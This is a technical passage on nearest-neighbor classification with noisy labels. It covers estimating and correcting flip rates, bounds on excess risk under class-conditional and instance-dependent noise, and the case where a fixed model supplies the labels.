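1. For each training example, compute the share of 1s among its k nearest neighbors, counting the example itself.
2. Take the smallest of these shares as the estimate of p0, and one minus the largest as the estimate of p1.
3. For a new item, answer 1 if the share of 1s among its k nearest neighbors is at least the corrected threshold, calculated with the two estimates.

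Substituting the estimates into the threshold formula gives the midpoint between the smallest and largest shares. In the worked example with p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.3, η̃ runs from 0.1 to 0.7, so the midpoint is 0.4, which is the correct threshold.

The smallest of many shares tends to be too low, because it comes from a neighborhood that happened to contain few recorded 1s. In 100 separate groups of 100 examples, all of them true 0s with p0 = 0.1, the expected share of 1s in each group is 10%, but the smallest of the 100 shares is typically about 3%. The estimate of p1 is too low for the same reason. This may explain why Gao and colleagues' estimates for the pendigits data were far too low.

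Reeve and Kabán bound this error by applying their pointwise bound to all n training examples at once. This replaces log(3/δ) with log(6n/δ) in the chance term and doubles the distance term. With 10,000 examples, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the chance term increases from 0.143 to 0.265.

Their Theorem 4.3 covers the complete method. It assumes that p0 + p1 < 1, that the range assumption holds, that η is measure-smooth with exponent λ and constant ω, and that the margin condition holds with exponent α and constant C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most

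C · (8/(1 − p0 − p1))^(α+1) · [√(log(18n/δ)/k) + 2ω(2k/n)^λ]^(α+1) + δ

(Their formula for excess risk again leaves out a factor of 2. With the usual definition, the first term doubles.)

The term in square brackets bounds the errors in η̃ and in both estimated rates. To recover η from η̃, we divide by 1 − p0 − p1, which magnifies these errors. The method can therefore disagree with the Bayes classifier only where η is within a distance ε of one half, where ε is proportional to 1/(1 − p0 − p1). Under the margin condition, the excess risk is at most proportional to ε^(α+1), which is why the bound contains (1 − p0 − p1)^(−(α+1)). For α = 1, this factor is 2.8 when the rates are 0.1 and 0.3, and 11 when they are 0.3 and 0.4.

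The squeeze would produce the same factor even if we knew the error rates. Estimating them adds only constants and a logarithmic factor. With the best k, the excess risk shrinks like n^(−λ(α+1)/(2λ+1)), which matches the best possible rate with correct labels up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem's numerical guarantee is weak. In the worked example with 10,000 training examples, the bound is above 1 for every k, and lowering it to 0.1 would take billions of examples.

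Measure-smoothness makes the rates easy to estimate. In the worked example, λ = 1 and ω = 3, so if η is 0 at some point, it is at most 0.1 across the nearest 1/30 of the data. That is roughly 330 of 10,000 examples. On these, η̃ is between 0.10 and 0.16, so the share of 1s among their noisy labels is close to p0.

### Extremes in sparse regions

The range assumption alone does not guarantee such a region. Without further conditions, estimates of the flip rates can converge arbitrarily slowly. In 2015, Scott obtained an error of order 1/√n by assuming that η is exactly 0 on one region and exactly 1 on another, each containing a positive share of the data.

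In their second 2019 paper, Reeve and Kabán study the cases in between, where η may approach 0 and 1 only in the tails of the distribution. They measure how quickly this happens with a number τ, which we can call the range exponent. Among the points where the density is above some level t, η must come within a constant times t^τ of 0 at some points and of 1 at others. If η reaches both 0 and 1 at points with positive density, the condition holds for every τ.

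Their example has inputs on a line with density e^(−|x|)/2 and η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−τx)). As x decreases below 0, the density falls like e^(−|x|) and η falls like e^(−τ|x|), which is proportional to the density raised to the power τ. Where the density has dropped to 1% of its peak on that side, η is 0.01 if τ = 1, but 0.24 if τ = 0.25. Only half a percent of the data lies beyond that point, so a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 50 examples from which to detect that η continues down to 0.

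How far into the tail should we look? At a point with density t, the error in estimating η̃ is of order (tn)^(−β/(2β+d)), where β is the Hölder exponent and d the dimension. This error grows as t gets smaller. But η at the best point with density t is still about t^τ away from its extreme, and this gap shrinks as t gets smaller. Setting the two equal gives an error in the estimated flip rates of order

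n^(−τβ/(τ(2β+d)+β))

Raising this to the power α + 1, as in Theorem 4.3, gives its effect on the excess risk. Reeve and Kabán prove that the best possible excess risk over all methods is of order n^(−r), up to logarithmic factors, where r is the smaller of

γβ(α+1) / (γ(2β+d) + αβ) and τβ(α+1) / (τ(2β+d) + β)

The expression with γ, which describes how much data lies in sparse regions, is the optimal exponent for correct labels. The expression with τ, the range exponent, reflects the difficulty of estimating the flip rates, and it is smaller when τα is less than γ. For example, if α = β = d = γ = 1 and τ = 0.25, the expression with γ is 2/4 = 0.5 and the expression with τ is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.286.

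| Range exponent τ | Exponent of the excess risk | Extra data needed to halve the excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
| 0.25 | 0.286 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 0.154 | 91 times |

The lower bound applies to every method because the same data can be consistent with different values of p0. Suppose the lowest η̃ that can be detected from a sample is 0.2. Then p0 may be 0.2, or it may be smaller because η̃ keeps falling in a tail that the sample barely reaches. The two cases have different thresholds, so they need different answers for items near the boundary, even where data are plentiful. The proof constructs a pair of distributions of this kind.

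The plain minimum and maximum would be unreliable in sparse regions, because shares there vary a lot by chance. Reeve and Kabán therefore subtract a safety margin before taking the maximum. They compute the share minus √(log(4n/δ)/k) for every training example and every k, and use the largest result as their estimate of 1 − p1. They can search over all k because averaging over more neighbors never pushes a share's expected value above the true maximum. For p0, they do the same with the labels reversed. With high probability, both estimated rates are at least as large as the true ones, whereas the plain method tends to underestimate them. The margin can be large. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.37 for k = 100 and still 0.07 for k = 2,500.

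They also need to choose k for each new item. The error rate on held-out noisy labels can favor the wrong classifier here, so they instead compute a confidence interval for η̃ at each k and increase k until the intervals no longer have a value in common, which indicates that the neighbors have become too different from the item. The complete method attains the best possible exponent, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the density or any of the exponents.

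### When the correction does harm

Suppose η ranges from a to b instead of from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, the estimated threshold is the midpoint of the range of η̃. The method therefore predicts 1 when η is above (a + b)/2, whatever the flip rates are. This is correct only if the range of η is centered on one half.

For example, a labeler might have p0 = p1 = 0.1 on a task where η ranges from 0.2 to 1. The noise is uniform, so the plain vote with its threshold of 0.50 is consistent. But the method estimates p0 as the smallest value of η̃, which is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.26. Its estimate of p1 is correct at 0.1. It therefore raises the threshold to (1 + 0.26 − 0.1)/2 = 0.58 and, even with unlimited data, answers 0 for every item with η between 0.5 and 0.6, where 1 is the better answer.

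Blanchard and colleagues show that the range assumption fails even for a task as simple as separating two normal distributions with different spreads. Suppose the classes are equally common, with centers two units apart and standard deviations of 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. Class 1 is spread out enough to contribute some examples even where class 0 is most dominant, so η never falls below about 0.20. About 5% of the data lies where η is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the unnecessary correction increases the error rate by roughly half a percentage point. The problem shrinks quickly as the classes move apart, with the minimum of η falling to 0.03 when the centers are four units apart and 0.001 when they are six units apart.

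The method can also succeed when the range assumption fails. For the product reviews, η ranges from 0.05 to 0.90, so the estimated rates are 0.074 and 0.348 instead of 0.04 and 0.28. Both estimates are too high, but their errors partly cancel in the threshold, which is 0.363 instead of 0.38. The mixed reviews, at 0.448, are still above it.

Whether η gets close to 0 and 1 depends on the inputs as well as the task. *Beyond Images* (2022) notes that examples with a practically certain class, known as anchor points, are hard to find when the features are lower quality. We can't tell from the noisy labels whether anchor points are missing, because a labeler's errors and an uncertain task narrow the range of η̃ in the same way.

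Knowing how common the classes are can replace the range assumption. Menon and colleagues studied the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes. They proved that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on noisy labels also has the lowest balanced error on true labels, whatever the flip rates are. This classifier answers 1 wherever η̃ is above the share of 1s among the noisy labels. When the two classes are equally common, the balanced error is the ordinary error rate. Half of all reviews have true label 1, and 38% of the class-conditional labeler's labels are 1s, so the threshold is 0.38. This equals the corrected threshold, and we didn't have to estimate either flip rate. If the classes are not equally common, minimizing the balanced error is a different goal from minimizing the error rate.

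### Agreement among close neighbors

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, estimate the flip rates without having to find anchor points. They assume that every example has the same true label as its two nearest neighbors, and that the labeler's errors on the three are independent given that true label. Any disagreement among the three noisy labels must then come from the labeler's errors.

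For two classes, we can solve for the rates directly. Let q be the share of true 1s. Write u = 1 − p1 for the probability that a true 1 is recorded as 1, and v = p0 for the probability that a true 0 is. Let c₁ be the share of examples recorded as 1, c₂ the share where the example and its nearest neighbor are both recorded as 1, and c₃ the share where all three are. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply within each class:

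c₁ = qu + (1 − q)v

c₂ = qu² + (1 − q)v²

c₃ = qu³ + (1 − q)v³

We can count c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the noisy data, which leaves three equations for the three unknowns. Let s = u + v and m = uv. Both u and v solve the equation z² = sz − m. Multiplying it by q for u and by 1 − q for v, and adding the results, gives c₂ = sc₁ − m. If we multiply by z before doing the same, we get c₃ = sc₂ − mc₁. Solving these two linear equations gives

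s = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) and m = sc₁ − c₂

The denominator equals q(1 − q)(u − v)², which is positive as long as both classes occur and p0 + p1 < 1. The two solutions of z² − sz + m = 0 are u and v, and u is the larger because p0 + p1 < 1.

For example, suppose that 34% of examples are recorded as 1, that 20.2% are recorded as 1 and have a nearest neighbor also recorded as 1, and that 13.78% are recorded as 1 and have their two nearest neighbors both recorded as 1. Then s = 0.06912/0.0864 = 0.8 and m = 0.07, so u = 0.7 and v = 0.1. The flip rates are therefore p0 = 0.1 and p1 = 0.3, and 40% of the true labels are 1s.

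Pairs of labels alone would not be enough to determine the error rates. Uniform noise with a flip rate of about 16.5%, on data with 26% true 1s, would also make a single label 1 in 34% of cases and both labels in a pair 1 in 20.2%. But it would make all three labels 1 in 15.5% of cases instead of 13.8%, so the triples distinguish the two explanations.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes. They assume the matrix of flip rates is invertible and the correct label is the most common one for each class. In practice, they find neighbors using a network's representation, count the patterns of one, two and three labels, and search for the rates that best reproduce these counts. All examples contribute to the counts, while the method of extremes depends on a few neighborhoods. The error is of order 1/√n under simplifying conditions, including equal off-diagonal flip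 rates.

The requirement that neighbors share a true label is hard to meet when the task itself is uncertain. Two people who write similar mixed reviews have the same true label only 52% of the time. If the labeler made no errors on the product reviews, and each review's two nearest neighbors came from its own cluster, the formulas would still give p0 = 0.08 and p1 = 0.15, because they attribute every disagreement to the labeler.

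The method of Zhu and colleagues is most reliable when every input's correct answer is certain, but in that case a plain vote over many neighbors needs no correction as long as both flip rates are below one half. The method still helps when one class has a flip rate above one half, which the two-class formulas allow. Outside neighbor votes, Zhu and colleagues use the estimated rates to adjust the loss when training neural networks.

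They measured how often neighbors share a true label on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each dataset, they trained a network until it reproduced its training labels almost perfectly, then took its representation.

| Labels used to train the network | Triples with one true label, CIFAR-10 | Triples with one true label, CIFAR-100 |
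| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| 20% wrong | 89.1% | 84.3% |
| 40% wrong | 79.9% | 68.3% |

The figures for correct labels are weak evidence about new data, since the network had memorized the true labels of these photos. With 40% wrong labels, between a fifth and a third of the triples violate the assumption. Zhu and colleagues argue that if the probability that a neighbor has a different true label is small, the error in the estimated rates is correspondingly small.

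They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the CIFAR-10 photos, one worker per photo. For each true class, the errors in the ten estimated label probabilities added up to about 0.10 on average. A network trained with the estimated rates reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for ordinary training and 90.4% for Co-Teaching, the best of the other methods. Each figure is the method's highest accuracy during training, measured on correct test labels that would not be available in practice.

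Independent errors matter as much as shared true labels. Suppose an example and its two neighbors always receive the same noisy label, right or wrong. Then c₁, c₂ and c₃ are equal, and the formulas give s = 1 and m = 0. Both estimated flip rates are zero, even if the labeler mislabels a large share of the examples.

The method also assumes that the flip rates are the same everywhere. To relax this assumption, Zhu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 300 overlapping groups of 250 neighboring photos and estimated separate rates in each. When 60% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the photo, this raised accuracy to 77.4%, from 70.7% with a single set of rates. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8% at the same noise level. With 100 classes there are about 10,000 flip rates to estimate, and each CIFAR-100 group had only 10,000 photos.

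## Errors that depend on the example (2018 to 2026)

A corrected threshold is a single number for the whole dataset, so it suits a labeler whose flip rates are the same everywhere. Under instance-dependent noise, most labels can be right for one kind of example, such as plain reviews, and wrong for another, such as sarcastic ones.

### When the noisy majority is right

Cannings and colleagues give an exact condition for the more probable noisy label to match the more probable true label at x. It follows from the general formula for η̃. Subtracting one half and collecting terms gives

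η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − p0(x) − p1(x))(η(x) − 1/2) − (p1(x) − p0(x))/2

The first term is the squeeze toward one half. The second is a push, toward 0 if the labeler flips true 1s more often than true 0s, and toward 1 in the opposite case. As long as p0(x) + p1(x) < 1, the squeeze alone never changes the majority, so only the push can. Its size relative to the first term is

a(x) = (p1(x) − p0(x)) / ((2η(x) − 1)(1 − p0(x) − p1(x)))

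and the equation becomes

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − p0(x) − p1(x))(1 − a(x))(η(x) − 1/2)

The two majorities therefore agree where a(x) is below 1 and disagree where it is above 1. This is part (i) of Theorem 1 in Cannings and colleagues' paper. It excludes points where η is exactly one half, since either answer is fine there. Where a(x) is negative, the labeler's bias favors the more probable class.

For the class-conditional review labeler, a(x) is 0.44 for praise, −0.39 for complaints and 1.76 for mixed reviews, so only the mixed reviews are in the disagreement set. The instance-dependent labeler fails on the mixed reviews for a different reason. It mislabels 60% of them in each class, so p0(x) + p1(x) is 1.2 and the squeeze is negative.

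The condition is strictest near the boundary. Suppose the two flip rates add up to 0.3. At η = 0.9, the majorities agree however the 0.3 is split between the classes. At η = 0.6, the condition requires the rates to differ by less than 0.14, and at η = 0.51 by less than 0.014.

Part (ii) of the theorem bounds the excess risk. It assumes that p0(x) + p1(x) is at most 2p* everywhere, with p* below one half, and that a(x) is at most some a* below 1. Then for any classifier,

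excess risk on true labels ≤ (excess risk on noisy labels) / ((1 − 2p*)(1 − a*))

To see why, suppose a classifier gives the less probable answer at x. Its chance of error there rises by |2η(x) − 1| on true labels and by |2η̃(x) − 1| on noisy ones. By the equation above, the second increase is at least (1 − 2p*)(1 − a*) times the first, and averaging over x gives the bound. By Stone's theorem, the vote's excess risk on noisy labels goes to zero, so its excess risk on true labels does too.

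For example, let p0 = 0.20 and p1 = 0.25 on mixed reviews. Then a(x) is 0.45, η̃ is 0.53, and the bound's multiplier is 3.3, so one percentage point of excess risk on noisy labels can mean up to 3.3 points on true labels.

This multiplier depends on the worst point in the data, even if very few examples lie near it. Cannings and colleagues' Proposition 1 allows a smaller multiplier. If the majorities agree everywhere, then for any κ > 0 the excess risk on true labels is at most κ times the excess risk on noisy labels, plus the share of the data where |2η − 1| exceeds κ|2η̃ − 1|. Suppose the ratio of |2η − 1| to |2η̃ − 1| is at most 2 on 95% of the data and 100 on the rest, and the vote's excess risk on noisy labels is 0.01. With κ = 100 the bound is 1, which is useless. With κ = 2 it is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

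### Three labelers with the same accuracy

The condition is much simpler when each input determines its true label. If η(x) = 1, then a(x) < 1 means p1 − p0 < 1 − p0 − p1, or p1(x) < 1/2. If η(x) = 0, the condition is p0(x) < 1/2. In both cases, the labeler must be right more than half the time at x. Its error rate on the other class doesn't matter, because that class doesn't occur at x.

The table compares four labelers, each wrong on 16% of examples. The first has the same error rate everywhere. The second is wrong on 10% of examples in nine tenths of the data and on 70% in the remaining tenth (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.16). The third is always wrong in one region that holds 16% of the data and never wrong outside it. The fourth is wrong 51% of the time in a region that holds 31.4% of the data and never wrong outside it. All figures assume that errors are independent given the inputs,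 and that an example's neighbors lie in its own region and share its true label.

| Labeler | One neighbor | Vote of 7 | Limit for large votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% wrong everywhere | 16% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 10% wrong on nine tenths, 70% on one tenth | 16% | 9.0% | 10% |
| Always wrong on one 16% region | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 51% wrong on 31.4% of the data | 16% | 16.4% | 31.4% |

A large vote corrects all of the first labeler's errors and none of the third's. With the second labeler, it corrects every error in the good region but gets every example in the bad region wrong. Seven neighbors do slightly better than a thousand with this labeler, because a small vote in the bad region is sometimes right by chance.

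The fourth labeler is close to the worst case. A labeler with an overall error rate of 16% is wrong more than half the time on less than 32% of the data, so the limit for large votes is always between 0 and 32%. Where it falls in that range depends on whether the errors are concentrated on particular examples, so average accuracy alone doesn't determine it. Whether AI supervisors' errors are concentrated in this way is an empirical question.

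### Errors that grow near the boundary

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018) study boundary-consistent noise, in which harder examples have higher flip rates. Their paper, *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, is the journal version of their 2016 preprint. In one variant, as Cannings and colleagues describe it, the flip rates depend on x only through η(x), rising as η goes from 0 to one half and falling as it goes from one half to 1.

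If both classes have the same flip rate at each x, below one half, the disagreement set is empty however the rate varies with x, but that variation can affect ranking. Suppose a labeler flips 45% of the praise and 10% of the mixed reviews, regardless of the true class. Then η̃ is 0.54 for praise and 0.58 for mixed reviews. A large vote still gives 1 for both, but sorting reviews by the share of 1s would put the mixed reviews above the praise. If we swap the two rates, so that the harder reviews get more errors, η̃ is 0.82 for praise and 0.51 for mixed reviews, and the order is correct.

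Menon and colleagues prove a general version of this for the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random true 1 gets a higher score than a random true 0. Under boundary-consistent noise, a method that learns to maximize this area on noisy labels also maximizes it on true labels, given enough data. Isotron is an existing algorithm that fits a linear score and an increasing function that turns scores into probabilities. They also prove that when the true labels follow a model of this form, Isotron learns it from boundary-consistent noisy labels without knowing the flip rates.

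Errors near the boundary still harm the vote considerably, because the vote must be most precise there. The next result quantifies the harm.

### When wrong labels help

Cannings and colleagues' Theorem 3, which gave the excess risk under uniform noise, also covers some noise that varies with the example. Near the boundary, the flip rates must have the form

p0(x) = g(η(x)) and p1(x) = g(1 − η(x))

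for a smooth function g. The chance of mislabeling a true 0 then depends only on how much it looks like a 1, and the chance of mislabeling a true 1 depends in the same way on how much it looks like a 0. Cannings and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose chance of calling a malignant tumor benign depends on how malignant it appears. At η = 1/2 both flip rates equal g(1/2), so the boundary stays in place.

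To find how fast η̃ moves away from one half, write η(x) = 1/2 + t and substitute into the equation for η̃(x) − 1/2:

η̃(x) − 1/2 = t(1 − g(1/2 + t) − g(1/2 − t)) + (g(1/2 + t) − g(1/2 − t))/2

For small t, the last term is about t·g′(1/2), where g′ is the slope of g. So η̃(x) − 1/2 is approximately m·t, with

m = 1 − 2g(1/2) + g′(1/2)

Under uniform noise, g is constant and m is 1 − 2p, as before. In general, m takes the place of 1 − 2p in all the earlier formulas, so the excess risk at the best k changes by a factor of

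m^(−8/(d+4))

The noise makes the vote more accurate if m is above 1, which happens when g′(1/2) > 2g(1/2).

Cannings and colleagues give the example g(1/2 + t) = g₀(1 + h₀t), for which m = 1 + (h₀ − 2)g₀. With g₀ = 0.1 and h₀ = 6, m is 1.4. In five dimensions, the excess risk is then 1.4^(−8/9) = 0.74 times what it would be with correct labels, or about a quarter lower. The table compares this with other values of h₀, always with 10% of the labels wrong at the boundary.

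| h₀ | m | Excess risk, d = 5 | Excess risk, d = 20 | Correct labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (constant rate) | 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 19,600 |

Labels with errors can be more useful than labels without them. Consider a point with η = 0.6 and h₀ = 6. The labeler flips 16% of the true 0s there but only 4% of the true 1s, so η̃ = 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.64. Most of its errors replace the less probable label with the more probable one. A vote of 101 such labels picks the less probable label about 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% for true labels.

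So noise can help only where the true labels are uncertain. If each input determines its label, every true label is already the best prediction, and label errors can only make predictions worse. The noise also leaves the Bayes risk unchanged. It makes the classifier approach that risk faster, but under the theorem's conditions this happens only when the dataset is large and η is smooth near the boundary.

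Boundary-consistent noise never qualifies. If g is smooth, rising up to 1/2 and falling after it, its slope there is zero, so m = 1 − 2g(1/2). The excess risk is then the same, to leading order, as under uniform noise with the boundary's flip rate. A labeler that errs on 10% of examples overall but on 40% at the boundary has m = 0.2. In five dimensions, its excess risk is 4.2 times that of correct labels, compared with 1.22 times for 10% uniform noise.

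### Relative signal strength

These results of Cannings and colleagues apply when the two majorities agree. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, dropped that requirement. They measure how much a noisy label reveals at each point by the relative signal strength, which for two classes is

M(x) = (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative

M(x) is zero on the disagreement set and positive wherever the noisy majority is right. For the uniform review labeler, it is 0.68 everywhere. For the class-conditional labeler, it is 0.38 for praise, 0.95 for complaints and 0 for mixed reviews. For the noise that helps, it is 1.4 near the boundary.

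With more than two classes, we compare the most probable label with each alternative. For each alternative, we divide the label's lead among noisy labels by its lead among true labels. The signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. For example, suppose the answer is certainly class 2, and the noisy labels are 30% class 1, 60% class 2 and 10% class 3. Class 2's lead among true labels is 1 over each alternative, and its smallest lead among noisy labels is 0.6 − 0.3, so the signal strength is 0.3.

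For any classifier and any κ > 0, Zhu and colleagues prove that

excess risk on true labels ≤ (share of data with M(x) ≤ κ) + (1/κ) × (excess risk on noisy labels)

As the vote learns to predict noisy labels, the second term goes to zero for each κ. Letting κ shrink then leaves only the share of the data with no signal. For example, with the second of the three labelers, M(x) is 0.8 on nine tenths of the data and 0 on the rest, so the limit is at most 10%, which matches the exact value in the table.

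Their lower bound concerns every method that learns from noisy labels alone. Consider all problems with K classes in which M(x) is above κ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data. For any method that learns from n examples, there is a problem in this group on which its expected excess risk is at least

((K − 1)/K) × ε + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. With two classes the first term is ε/2. We can see where it comes from by imagining a tenth of the data in which every noisy label is 1. Either the labeler is right there or it is wrong every time, and the training data look the same in both cases. A coin toss for each item is wrong on half of that tenth, and no strategy can guarantee less.

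Ignoring the noise nearly matches this bound. Zhu and colleagues consider empirical risk minimization, which picks, from a family of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training labels. If the family contains the best predictor of the noisy label, the expected excess risk is at most ε plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithmic factors, where V measures the size of the family. The first term is ε instead of ε/2 because this method fits the labels even in the region without signal, where guessing at random would be safer.

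They also extend the result to K classes for tasks where each point has one certain answer. The noise then leaves the best predictions unchanged exactly when, at every point, the labeler gives the correct label more often than any other. With ten classes, a labeler that is right 11% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes meets this condition. If the answers may be uncertain and we want a guarantee for every possible task, the errors at each point must be spread evenly over the wrong classes. With two classes, both must have the same flip rate at each point, and it must be below one half.

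### Human errors in photo labels

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea of ignoring noise on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are the CIFAR photos with labels from human annotators. A whole network trained on noisy labels tends to reproduce the errors, so they separated learning the representation from fitting the classifier. They took each photo's representation from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted an ordinary linear classifier to the noisy labels without any correction.

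| Labels | Linear classifier on DINOv2 | ProMix, a method for noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10N, four less noisy sets | 98.7% to 98.8% | 97.4% to 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest set (40% wrong) | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% |

The table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from ignoring noise and how much from DINOv2. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy depends on the quality of the representation, but that it falls only slightly as noise increases for every representation they tried. A ResNet-50 that they trained end to end on the noisy labels got steadily worse as noise increased.

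Their estimate of the signal strength is more informative about the errors. They fitted one linear classifier to the correct labels and another to the noisiest set, and used their predicted probabilities in place of η and η̃. By this estimate, the region without signal holds at most 4% of the data, although 40% of the labels are wrong. So most of these annotators' mistakes were spread out enough that the correct label was still the most common among similar photos. The estimate depends on both linear models being accurate, and Zhu and colleagues present it as a conjecture.

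### What the noisy labels cannot reveal

The methods for class-conditional noise estimate the flip rates where the answer is certain and then apply them everywhere. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that this breaks down if the rates can vary freely with x. Let ρ be an upper bound, below 1, on p0(x) + p1(x) at every point. They prove that for any method and any number of noisy examples, some problem gives an expected excess risk of at least

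ρ/16

This holds even among problems that satisfy the margin condition and in which each class has a point with positive probability where its label is certain.

Their proof uses three inputs, a, b and c. The true label is always 1 at a and always 0 at c. There are two possibilities at b, shown here for ρ = 0.4.

| | η(b) | p0(b) | p1(b) | η̃(b) | Best answer at b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
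| First case | 0.625 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second case | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In both cases, each noisy label at b is equally likely to be either class, and the noisy labels at a and c also follow the same distribution. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the cases, and knowing the certain answers at a and c doesn't help determine the flip rates at b. If b holds a quarter of the data, a wrong choice there adds 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the error rate. In at least one of the two cases, any method must add at least half of that on average, or about 0.031, which is slightly more than the theorem's 0.4/16 = 0.025.

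Im and Grigas also prove that a classifier trained by empirical risk minimization on the noisy labels has a risk at most 3ρ above that of the best classifier in its family, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They conclude that ignoring the noise is optimal and that more sophisticated methods are unnecessary without further assumptions. But this upper bound is 48 times their lower bound, and for ρ = 0.4 it is 1.2, while excess risk can never exceed 1. Their abstract describes ρ as the average noise rate, but in the theorems it is a bound on the sum of the two noise rates at every point.

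Both lower bounds describe the worst labeler in a very broad group, so they rule out a correction that works for every pattern of errors. A correction can still work for a narrower group. In the earlier worked example with constant flip rates, correcting the threshold removed 7.4 percentage points of error. Correcting instance-dependent noise requires information that the noisy labels do not contain. Im and Grigas mention earlier methods that use labels checked by experts, a confidence score for each label, or an assumption about which parts of an input cause errors.

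### Adding a small audited set

Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, combine n examples that have only noisy labels with a much smaller number, n₀, for which experts have also supplied the true label. Their motivating case is a collection of chest X-rays in which software extracted most labels from health records and radiologists checked a few. The method has four steps:

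1. Estimate η̃ from the large noisy set.
2. Estimate the flip rates from the audited set, by comparing each noisy label with the true one.
3. Compare η̃(x) with the corrected threshold, (1 + p0(x) − p1(x))/2, which may now differ from point to point. If η̃(x) is above it by more than a safety margin, relabel the example as 1. If it is below by more than the margin, relabel it as 0.
4. Deal with the examples inside the margin, then train a new classifier on everything.

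In step 4, one option is to pay experts to label the remaining examples. The other is to estimate η(x) by reversing the squeeze, then draw a new random label on each pass through the training data, using the estimate as the probability of a 1. A fixed label would turn an estimate of 0.51 into a certain 1. Zhu and colleagues choose the safety margin by cross-validation on the audited examples.

If the flip rates are constant within each class, the audited set only has to estimate those two rates. Suppose experts check 100 reviews from the class-conditional labeler, 50 of each true class, and 20 are mixed reviews. A vote among the 20 true labels gives the worse answer for mixed reviews about 13% of the time. If we instead use all 100 reviews to estimate the threshold and compare it with η̃ = 0.448 from the large noisy set, we get the worse answer only about 3% of the time (without a safety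 margin).

In their Theorem 1, the squared error in the estimated threshold and η̃ is then of order 1/n₀ plus a term that shrinks with n. If experts label the uncertain examples, the final classifier's excess risk shrinks at the rate its learning algorithm achieves on n relabeled examples, not n₀. If that rate were n^(−1/2), ignoring constants, 100 correct labels alone would give an excess risk of 0.1, and adding 10,000 noisy ones would reduce it to 0.01.

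Step 4 also requires more expert labels. Under the margin condition, the share of uncertain examples is at most proportional to the estimation error raised to the power α. With α = 1 and n₀ = 100, this is on the order of 10%, so experts would need to label about 1,000 more reviews. Training on all 1,100 correct labels and ignoring the noisy ones would give about 0.03 by the same rough calculation, so the true gain is a factor of three instead of ten. Random labels avoid the extra expert labeling, but they are only as good as the estimated flip rates, whose accuracy depends on n₀.

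When the flip rates vary with x, we have to estimate two functions from the audited set, and the error of those estimates replaces the 1/n₀ in the bound. If the rates are about as irregular as a function with bounded slope in five dimensions, that error shrinks roughly like n₀^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many audited examples, compared with four times for constant rates. We could then estimate η directly from the same audited examples at the same rate. The noisy data improve on this only if the labeler's errors follow a simpler pattern than the task, for example if the flip rates depend on a few properties of an X-ray, such as how blurred it is.

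The method also assumes that p0(x) + p1(x) is below 1 everywhere. The instance-dependent review labeler violates this assumption, so the comparison in step 3 would give the wrong result on mixed reviews.

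## When the labels come from a fixed model (2020 to 2026)

A language model that always outputs its most probable answer gives the same text the same label every time, whereas a person who labels the same review twice may give two different answers. On each input, the model is either always right or always wrong, so its flip rate there is 0 or 1. Lang and colleagues point out that this rules out class-conditional noise, and they argue that even instance-dependent noise describes the model's errors poorly.

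### Why the vote copies the supervisor

The recorded label at x is always the weak supervisor's label, s(x), so η̃(x) equals s(x), which is 0 or 1. If each input determines its true label, the disagreement set is the set of inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. By Stone's theorem, the vote's error rate measured against the supervisor's labels goes to zero as k goes to infinity and k/n goes to zero. In the limit, the vote therefore reproduces the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, as it did for the earlier labeler that was always wrong in one region.

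The earlier methods for correcting the threshold don't help here, because they need the error rates p0(x) and p1(x) to sum to less than 1. Suppose the true label at x is uncertain. If s(x) = 1, the supervisor records every true 0 at x as 1 and every true 1 correctly, so p0(x) = 1 and p1(x) = 0. If s(x) = 0, the rates are reversed. They sum to 1 in both cases, so once we know the text, the supervisor's label adds no information about the true answer.

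Sampling the supervisor's answers doesn't change the limit either. If the supervisor gives label 1 a probability of 0.7 at x and samples its answer, η̃(x) is 0.7. A vote over many neighbors then returns 1, the same answer as before.

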